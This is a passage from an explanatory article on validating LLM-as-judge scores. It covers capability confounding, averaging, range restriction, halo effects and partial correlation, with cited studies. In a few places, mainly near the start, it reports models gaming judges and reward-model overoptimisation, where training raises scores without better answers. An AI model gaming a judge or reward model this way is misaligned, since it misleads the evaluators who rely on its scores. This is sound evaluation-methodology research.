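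Training a model to score higher is riskier, because changing the model may break the link that produced the correlation. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four versions of the law from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the causal version, a metric and a goal correlate without either causing the other, so raising the metric may not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which being more informative makes answers both longer and better. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, may learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better.

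Judge A can't observe capability directly, so it presumably responds to signs of it in the text, such as fluency or a wide range of facts. A model can learn to produce these without forecasting any better. Training that raised capability itself would improve the forecasts too, so the damage isn't certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case, in which the goal still reaches its maximum even though its correlation with the proxy fades, and a strong case, in which the goal falls to its minimum.

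Experiments have also had mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges received nearly the highest possible scores from them. A stronger reference judge also rated the models as improved when the training judge reasoned before scoring, but its ratings showed severe gaming when the training judge did not. The reference judge was also a language model, so its agreement could mean that the answers were better or that they had some feature that both judges rewarded.

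A new kind of model may not fit the old correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. An equally specialised forecasting system might predict events very well but explain its predictions badly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, partly because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given, and understate the accuracy of stronger ones. Ordinary progress can therefore cause problems too, because a judge validated on weaker models may underrate a new model that surpasses it.

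Finally, the confounding matters whenever someone makes a claim about the quality a score is named after. If a developer trains a larger model and judge A's average rises, the developer has no basis for announcing that the model now reasons more soundly. Ren and colleagues call the equivalent practice in safety research, presenting capability gains as safety gains, "safetywashing".

### Qualities that do not rise with capability

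Some qualities are unrelated to capability or decline as it grows. When the outcome is one of these, we can no longer assume that almost any score will correlate with it. Ren and colleagues used the first principal component of 12 benchmarks to give each chat model a capability score, then correlated that score with safety benchmarks on which a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
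|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
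| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how models behave did not. Ren and colleagues advise against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability. The figures are for chat models from 2024 or earlier, and the signs of the correlations could be different now.

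When the outcome is resistance to sycophancy, *b* is about −0.67, so a judge like A would correlate with it at 0.9 × −0.67, or about −0.60. A clearly positive correlation would be much better evidence here than in forecasting, because the capability path produces a negative correlation for a judge that rewards capability.

The same negative path can make a good judge look bad. With *b* = −0.67 and *d* = 0.6, judge B's correlation is −0.40 + 0.36 = −0.04, even though its scores correlate with the named quality at 0.6. *Negative controls* describes a similar problem in epidemiology, where opposing biases can cancel and leave a result near zero.

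The way evaluators measure the outcome can change *b* as much as the choice of quality does. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that root mean square calibration error, a common measure of calibration, correlated with language models' accuracy at only 0.20. The Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because it also reflects how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators who validate a judge of calibration against Brier scores are therefore mostly validating it against accuracy.

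## Why averaging and a wide spread of models raise the correlation

The loadings in the linear model depend on the study's design as well as on the judge. A judge's loading on capability rises when evaluators average its scores over more answers or add weaker and stronger models to the sample. These choices can raise a barely detectable correlation between single answers to one close to 1 without making any of the judge's verdicts more accurate.

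### How averaging turns 0.05 into 0.96

In the forecasting example, suppose every forecast gets two scores, the judge's rating of the explanation and an accuracy score once the event resolves. Lasting differences between models account for only 5% of the variance in each score, and the rest comes from luck, the details of the particular answer and the judge's inconsistency. Suppose also that one shared factor, such as capability, causes the lasting differences in both scores, and that everything else is independent noise.

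If each score has a variance of 1, the shared part has a variance of 0.05 and the noise has a variance of 0.95. The two scores share nothing else, so their item-level correlation is 0.05.

Now the evaluators average *n* answers from each model. The shared part is the same in all of a model's answers, so its variance stays at 0.05. The noise partly cancels, and its variance falls to 0.95/*n*. The correlation between the averages is therefore

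*r* = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/*n*)

For 500 answers this is 0.05/0.0519, or about 0.96.

Multiplying the top and bottom by *n* gives the Spearman–Brown formula, *nr*₁/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*₁), where *r*₁ is the correlation for single items. Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, and psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add similar questions. The table again converts the correlations into chances, assuming normal distributions:

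| Answers averaged per model | Correlation | Chance that the two scores agree on the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.96 | 91% |

The correlation approaches 1 in this example only because a single factor drives all the lasting differences. If the lasting differences in the judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with those in accuracy, the averages over 500 answers would correlate at 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.77. More answers would bring the correlation closer to 0.8 but never above it. This limit is *ab* + *cd* in the linear model, so averaging removes the noise but not the confounding.

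### Reading a group as an individual

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how far correlations across groups can differ from correlations across their members. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946 across regions of the United States, but the correlation between race and illiteracy across individuals was 0.203. A region's schools affect all its residents, so regional averages partly reflect differences between regions rather than between the people in them. Inferring the individual correlation from the group correlation is known as the ecological fallacy.

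When evaluators validate a judge across models, the models are the groups and the answers are the individuals. In the example above, a single rating does barely better than a coin toss at identifying a good forecast, so a correlation of 0.96 across models does not mean that a high rating marks a good forecast. The system-level correlation also does not show whether the judge can pick out the sounder of two explanations by the same model, because averaging removes the differences between them.

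Groups can also affect a correlation without any averaging, if evaluators pool items from many groups. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes an extreme case from machine translation. In a 2024 competition for automatic metrics, the organisers included two that never received the translation they were scoring. One received only the original sentence and the other only a human translation of it, so each gave every system's translation of a sentence the same score. Across all English–German translations, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.26 and 0.25, presumably because they had learned which sentences are hard to translate. BLEU, a long-established metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, reached only 0.15. Among translations of the same sentence, the first two metrics had a correlation of zero with human ratings.

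Landesberg found a milder version of this in LLM judges. Besides the main experiment with GPT-5, the study had five judges score answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts and compared their scores with reference scores:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 |
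| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The overall figure is higher for every judge. The grouping variable in this table is prompt difficulty, not the model. In the main experiment, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When every model answers the same prompts, prompt difficulty affects all the averages alike, so it doesn't contribute to a system-level correlation. Differences between models then raise the correlation, as differences between prompts do in this table.

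### How the spread of models changes the correlation

If a judge's average score and the outcome each have a loading of 0.9 on capability and share nothing else, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Capability accounts for 81% of the variance in each, and everything else accounts for the remaining 19%.

Suppose the evaluators keep the same judge and scoring rule but choose models whose capabilities have half the standard deviation. The variance from capability falls to a quarter of its original value, 0.2025, while the other 0.19 stays the same, so the correlation falls to 0.2025/(0.2025 + 0.19), or about 0.52. With a fifth of the original standard deviation, the correlation is 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.19), or about 0.15.

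This is the same ratio of shared variance to total variance as in the averaging formula. Averaging raises the ratio by reducing the noise, and a wider range of models raises it by increasing the shared variance.

Narrowing the range can reveal a difference between judges that a wide range conceals. Judges A and B looked identical in the full sample, although only judge B responds to soundness. If capability varies less and soundness varies as much as before, their correlations separate:

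| Standard deviation of capability | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The evaluators would still need many models of similar strength to see this clearly, because with 20 models the standard error of each correlation in the bottom row is about 0.2.

Psychologists call this effect range restriction and usually know it from studies of admissions tests. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes two forms. Restriction is direct when selection uses the test itself, as in Austria, where medical schools admit students solely on an entrance exam. It is indirect when selection uses a third variable that correlates with the test, the outcome the test is meant to predict, or both. A study limited to leading models usually restricts the range indirectly, because developers and evaluators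 select those models for their capability rather than for their judge scores.

Range restriction can also make a useful test look useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who got in. The exam may have kept out those who would have failed. Similarly, a judge with a correlation of 0.15 among five leading models may still separate them from much weaker ones.

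Evaluators can widen the range without meaning to mislead anyone, for instance by adding a few old models as a sanity check. Landesberg measured the effect of a similar step on single answers. In the main experiment, adding an answer to each prompt from a model instructed to be unhelpful raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. GPT-5 ranked the bad answer below a reasonable one in 98% of the pairs that were not tied in either set of scores. Among the reasonable answers, it still agreed with the reference only 68% of the time.

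### Older evidence from translation and summarisation

Researchers working on automatic translation metrics ran into these problems before LLM judges existed. The Conference on Machine Translation tests metrics every year by correlating their scores with human ratings across the competing systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined how much the 2019 results depended on a few systems that were far better or worse than the rest. They removed every system whose human rating was more than 2.5 robust standard deviations (a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect) from the median.

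For English–German, removing two very bad systems out of 22 lowered BLEU's correlation with the human ratings from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the original text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of its apparent validity came from giving very bad systems low scores. For English–Kazakh, removing two of 11 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

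Outliers can lower a metric's correlation as well as raise it. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor English–Russian system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Removing outliers can therefore hide a metric's serious errors as well as its easy successes, and a scatter plot of all the systems is more informative than either correlation.

Mathur and colleagues also warn against reading too much into weak correlations among a few close systems. When they took German–English systems four at a time, BLEU's correlation was 1 for those ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. The two groups share three systems, so BLEU can't be that much better at judging one group than the other. Such systems differ so little that chance largely determines their order.

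In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers to see which comparisons researchers actually make. They found that new summarisation systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Yet researchers validated ROUGE on systems that often differed by 5 or 10 points.

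The team therefore recalculated the agreement between ROUGE and human ratings using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Systems | τ over all pairs | τ for pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
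| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

A τ of zero means ROUGE picked the system people preferred about half the time. BERTScore, a newer metric that compares meanings rather than exact words, did better, but its τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth of pairs.

These near-zero figures are uncertain. On SummEval, only about 24 of the 120 pairs lay within 0.5 points, and people had rated only 100 summaries per system. The human rankings were also unstable, since rankings from two random sets of documents agreed at a τ of only 0.8 to 0.85. The human ratings may have been too imprecise to show which of two close systems was better, in which case even an excellent metric would have scored poorly. Still, the results don't support using ROUGE to choose between close systems, even though the high overall figures had seemed to support it.

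### Recent evidence on LLM judges

The older metrics are much cruder than a current LLM judge, so the size of these effects may be different for the judge. Two 2026 studies compare judges with people on both single answers and whole models.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated the answers on five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. No judge rated answers from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the same answers.

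On single answers, the correlation between the judges' and the people's ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. On model averages, it ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness, so averaging did not make the judges good at assessing deference. Much of the noise remained because each model had only about 12 answers in this comparison, far fewer than the 500 in the example.

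The sample probably makes the judges look somewhat better than they are. Contreras chose the 300 answers to include low, middle and high judge scores, which widened the range. When each model's average judge score covered all 2,500 answers, the correlation for guardedness was 0.63 instead of 0.78. Part of that drop may have occurred because those averages included answers that people had not rated.

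The study also illustrates a kind of disagreement between judges and people that averaging does not remove. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with words per answer, compared with only 0.44 for the people's ratings. The judges seem to have treated verbosity as little more than length. Rating more answers would have made their averages more precise without bringing them closer to what people meant by the word.

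In the other study, Han and Kim tested the common belief that judges that disagree with people on many individual comparisons still rank systems much as people do. Before collecting results, they registered a prediction that their judges' median Cohen's κ would be below 0.6 and their median τ above 0.8. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

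The median κ was 0.217, as low as predicted, but the median τ was 0.667, lower than predicted. Rankings still agreed with people better than single verdicts did. Two judges ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human voters (τ = 0.889). Two others ordered six pairs differently (τ = 0.667), and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently (τ = 0.167). With only nine systems, reversing a few close pairs can change τ substantially.

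Han and Kim's analysis of sample sizes helps explain why averaging worked for only some judges. They took the 23 pairs of systems in which voters had a clear preference and drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favourite from 25 verdicts in 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so at any sample size tested in 16 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 in eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in six.

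In these pairs, the judge's average preference was either too close to even or on the wrong side. When it was on the wrong side, adding verdicts only made the wrong answer more certain. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. It ran with its reasoning switched off, so its results may not show its best performance. Because the voters are ordinary users, a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about which answers are better.

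### When a high system-level correlation is good evidence

Averaging also removes noise that has nothing to do with the judge. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, so an excellent forecast often looks bad afterwards. Even a perfect judge's soundness scores would correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts. Human ratings are noisy too. The people in Contreras's study agreed only modestly when rating the same answers, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43 (1 would be perfect agreement). In Han and Kim's study, identifying the voters' overall favourite took at least 50 human votes in eight of the 23 pairs, while the two best judges usually needed only 25 verdicts.

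A weak item-level correlation is therefore not enough to reject a judge. A long exam can measure a student well even though each question alone is a weak measure. If the purpose is to rank whole models, the average is what matters, and Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for that use. Deutsch and colleagues likewise think that steady gains in ROUGE over several years probably reflected better summaries, even though many of the individual gains did not.

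This defence weakens as the gap in capability between the models narrows. In the example with two loadings of 0.9, if the noise is normally distributed, the judge's scores and the outcome agree on which of two models is better more than 99% of the time when their capabilities differ by two standard deviations. They agree 87% of the time at a gap of one standard deviation, and 53% at a fifth of one. A system-level correlation of 0.81 is therefore good evidence that the judge can rank a leading model above one from several years ago, but it barely helps a buyer choose between two models of similar capability.

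## How model strength enters a judge's score

A judge's loading on capability, the *a* in the linear model, comes from features of the text that differ between strong and weak models. Strong models answer correctly more often, follow instructions more closely, write more fluently and stop when the answer is complete. Some of these features may be part of the quality the judge is meant to score, and others are not. A judge's overall impression of an answer may also affect its score on every criterion.

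### What a judge can respond to

Model strength most obviously enters a judge's score through correct content. A stronger model is right more often, and a judge that recognises right answers may reward them even when its instructions name some other quality. The influence of other features depends partly on what the judge can check answers against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges graded exam answers using a rubric that included the official answer. Differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores, and the judges favoured neither longer answers nor answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. Evaluators who rely on a later outcome usually have no official answer to supply.

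A judge's rubric can define a quality to include instruction following. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used a rubric in which "correctness" covers both factual accuracy and obedience to instructions about style, formatting and role-playing. Under this rubric, a weak model that knows the answer but ignores the requested format loses points for correctness.

Fluency seems to explain only a small part of a judge's preferences. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so fluent text usually has low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preference between two answers with the difference in their perplexity and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4, which would mean that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. However, the study was about bias between languages, and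 perplexity could not fully explain the judge's preference for English answers over Chinese ones. Fluency may matter more or less when both answers are in the same language.

### Ranking models from pairwise verdicts

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt tested whether a judge without an answer key can rank models by accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers. The main judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw a question with two models' answers and chose the answer it judged more likely to be correct.

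To turn these verdicts into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength *θ*. The probability that the judge prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s is

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*θⱼ* − *θᵢ*))

Two models of equal strength each win half of their comparisons with each other. A model one unit stronger than its opponent wins 73% of the time, and a model two units stronger wins 88%. The estimated strengths are the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable. Beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, so the models need not all face the same opponents equally often. Elo ratings, used in chess, approximate this calculation by updating the strengths after each game.

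| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Comparisons (approx.) | Kendall's τ with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 12 | 30,000 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 100,000 | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 115,000 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 5,000 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 10,000 | 0.56 |

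On the first four benchmarks, Spearman's correlation between strength and accuracy was above 0.9. The researchers kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, which makes ranking easier. However, relaxing this rule on GSM8K increased the number of models to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82.

The exception was SimpleQA, where the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Its pairwise verdicts still did much better than its verdicts on single answers, which gave a τ of 0.24.

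Two other weak judges show that a model ranking can depend only loosely on correct verdicts. Gemma 3 27B accepted 91.3% of the attempted SimpleQA answers as correct, although even the best models were right only about half the time. It rejected 7.6–21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and 1.2–2.2% of those from the three most accurate. That difference was enough to produce a τ of 0.67, even though the judge missed most of the errors. Phi-4 usually marked declined questions as incorrect, which penalised models that often decline to answer, such as Claude. Because the accuracy ranking counted only attempted questions, τ fell to −0.48.

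### Pairs that correctness cannot decide

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose between them by correctness, the quality named in its instructions. A judge that considered only correctness would have to guess on these pairs, and a ranking built from those guesses would be unrelated to accuracy.

When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from only these pairs, the average τ fell from 0.80 to 0.68. The judge's ranking and the accuracy ranking still ordered 84% of model pairs the same way, compared with 90% when all the comparisons were used.

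This comes close to isolating the confounder. In the linear model, it resembles holding the named quality constant and finding that the judge's scores still correlate with the outcome. The remaining agreement must come from something else in the answers that correlates with accuracy across models.

Because the ranking combines many comparisons, a slight preference for one model when correctness doesn't decide between the answers would be enough to put that model ahead. On MMLU-Pro, each pair of models met on up to 492 questions, and correctness would not decide about 285 of them. If a judge had a 55% chance of preferring one model on each of those questions, and its verdicts were independent, it would put that model ahead about 95% of the time.

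The isolation is incomplete because two correct answers can differ in quality. One may explain every step while the other reaches the right number through two errors that cancel. Two wrong answers can also differ, since one may go wrong only in the last line. A judge that prefers the better answer in such pairs is responding to a real difference in quality that the benchmark doesn't score. Some pairs may also be mislabeled, since automatic matching can reject a correct answer with unusual wording.

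*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used pairwise verdicts to predict models' capability on harder tasks. Its judges compared only transcripts in which both models had solved the task. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, against 0.86 for predictions from features that a program can compute directly from the transcripts, so the judges detected more than those features contain. Much of the information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. The improvement over a baseline that used only the models' scores on the easier tasks was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity, but not in mathematics or science.

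These judges seem to have relied on signs of strength that were typical of the models then available. When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the judges badly underestimated their mathematical ability. The mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37, and with so few models, that reduction could be due to chance.

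### The repetition experiment

Remeli and Hardt traced part of the judge's preference to a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then fails to stop. It may repeat the last sentence until it runs out of space, or invent further questions and answer them. They used another language model to detect echo and found it in 65% of the answers to BIG-Bench Hard. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 97.8% for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. Echo correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.5 and was also strongly associated with wrong answers.

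A correlation like this could arise because the judge notices the wrong answers and ignores the repetition. To test this, the researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo and added echo to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge was o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Repetition added to | How often o3 preferred answer A |
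|---|---|
| Neither answer | 65% |
| Answer A | 29% |
| Answer B | 81% |

Moving the repetition from B to A lowered o3's preference for A by 52 percentage points, although the correctness of the answers had not changed. In 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the same change had no clear effect. The preference for A fell by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 6.

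The second result applies to judges that can recognise the correct answer. The rankings came from gpt-oss-20b, which may rely on repetition more often because it is less able to tell which answer is right. In the forecasting example, no judge can know which forecast will turn out better, so to the judge most comparisons resemble the pairs that correctness cannot decide.

### What the result supports

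Remeli and Hardt find the results reassuring. Judges fall back on superficial cues, but the cues are informative because models that stop cleanly also tend to be more accurate. Remeli and Hardt also added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for answer length, headings, bold text, lists and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. Correcting for these features barely changed the rankings. These findings support the prediction claim that the verdicts can rank models like these by accuracy without an answer key.

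These figures can all be accurate without the judge measuring correctness. If the ranking stays largely the same when correctness can't influence the verdict, then agreement with the accuracy ranking is weak evidence that the judge detects correctness. The correction for style doesn't solve this problem because it adjusts only for the listed features. Anything else that strong models do consistently remains part of their estimated strength.

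The judge appears to respond both to correctness and to signs of a strong model. When only answer pairs with exactly one correct answer were counted, the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

The difference between the two readings would matter in practice if the developer of a weak model fixed its stopping problem, perhaps by cutting off everything after the final answer. The model would then win more comparisons without getting more questions right. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons and leave this to future work.

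### One impression across all criteria

Many judges score the same answer on several criteria. A rater's overall impression of an answer can influence each of these scores, which is called the halo effect. Because of this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time, citing research on human raters that goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

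Through the halo effect, a model's general capability can raise its scores for qualities that have little to do with capability. If knowledge, formatting and fluency make an explanation look good, they also raise its score for soundness.

Criteria can also affect one another more directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time, even when the answer being judged stays the same.

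Feuer and colleagues looked for both problems in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. Judges compared each model's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The team used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. If a judge based its verdict on the rubric, the prediction should be nearly perfect.

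| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict that the criteria leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this variance may have benign causes. The rubric asked judges to weigh the criteria differently for different kinds of request, which a regression with one set of weights can't fully reproduce. The team also recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a score from a judge's output, which happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in the settings the table covers. But these causes are unlikely to account for a figure near 90%.

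The criteria were hard to tell apart. In one setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, a correlation of 0.93 means that only 7% of each criterion's variance is specific to that criterion, and that 7% includes random error.

Some of the 0.93 correlation is probably real, however, so it can't be read as a measure of halo. The models in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model as weak as OPT-125M is worse in most respects. The rubric also explicitly links two criteria, correctness and conciseness, by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. Even a perfect judge would have produced correlated scores, and nobody knows how strong that correlation would have been.

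*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why a judge's consistency should be compared with that of error-free verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers for ten points each, and Zhu calculated how consistently the ten verdicts varied together. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Independent errors at the judge's actual rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but its errors clustered by question and within answers.

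In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), AI judges and people scored the same health advice in three Indian languages for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. It took all four possible independent dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the human scores, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 judges. Random error in the human scores may explain part of this gap, because errors that differ between criteria look like extra dimensions.

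On a second benchmark, five AI judges seemed to share an impression of the answers that people did not. When they rated whether an answer's language was acceptable, the average correlation between two judges was 0.36, the same as between two people, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.21. For task quality, which had requirements that raters could check, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. The study did not test whether the judges' shared impression follows model capability.

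Scores on different criteria can still diverge despite a halo effect. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, evaluated 49 models in conversations that called for emotional support. The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variance in nine criteria. But from GPT-4.1 to the generally stronger GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine criteria fell by only 0.32. A judge that scored every criterion from one impression would be unlikely to produce such a disproportionate drop on one of them. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving problems raised the advice score by 3.46 points, so the model could withhold advice but did not do so by default.

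### Judges and human raters on the same essays

A judge's halo is easier to interpret when compared with that of trained people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited 12 judges on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, after registering the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting data. Because students wrote the essays, the audit is evidence about how judges score, not about differences between models.

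The audit found that the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on average on the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, although all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge's severity alone does little harm when that judge scores every model, because it shifts all the averages together.

Changing the judge during a study can distort the results. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the essay scores by an average of 133 points, and replacing one Amazon model with its successor raised them by 125. The problem can arise when evaluators score each new model as it comes out, using a hosted judge that its provider sometimes updates. Newer models are usually stronger, so a more lenient update would raise the stronger models' scores and add to the correlation with capability, while a more severe one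 would reduce it. Evaluators can avoid this by rescoring all the answers with one version of the judge.

Sunkavalli measured halo by fitting a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion, then averaging the correlations between criteria in the residuals. This is stricter than correlating the raw scores, because good essays really do tend to be good in several respects.

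The registered comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people, with averages of 0.264 and 0.148. That exceeded the registered margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and it compared judges of Portuguese essays with human raters of English ones. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two of the English essay sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and the direction reversed:

| Essay set | Judges' halo | Halo of the two human raters |
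|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still regards the question as open, because the second comparison was not preregistered and was made after the first result was known. The figures also depend heavily on the analysis. Halo scores for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. Matching the human raters is also a low standard, since a judge with as much halo as they showed would still let its general impression affect its score on every criterion.

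Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median halo across six inexpensive judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced it for five of them. But separate scoring may not remove much of capability's effect on the scores. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria separately, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A judge that rates only soundness still reads the whole explanation, including its fluent prose and accurate facts.

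## Holding capability constant with statistics

Evaluators can try to remove the effect of capability from a judge's scores after scoring. The calculation is simple, but evaluators need an accurate measure of capability that doesn't already include the quality the judge is supposed to score.

### The partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two scores after subtracting the linear effect of a third from both. For judge score *J*, outcome *Y* and capability *G*, it is

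*r*(*J*, *Y* | *G*) = (*r*(*J*, *Y*) − *r*(*J*, *G*) × *r*(*Y*, *G*)) / √((1 − *r*(*J*, *G*)²) × (1 − *r*(*Y*, *G*)²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result to the variance that remains when capability is fixed. For judge A, which ignores soundness, and judge B, which responds to it, the formula recovers the earlier values from the three correlations alone:

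Judge A: (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8)/√(0.19 × 0.36) = 0

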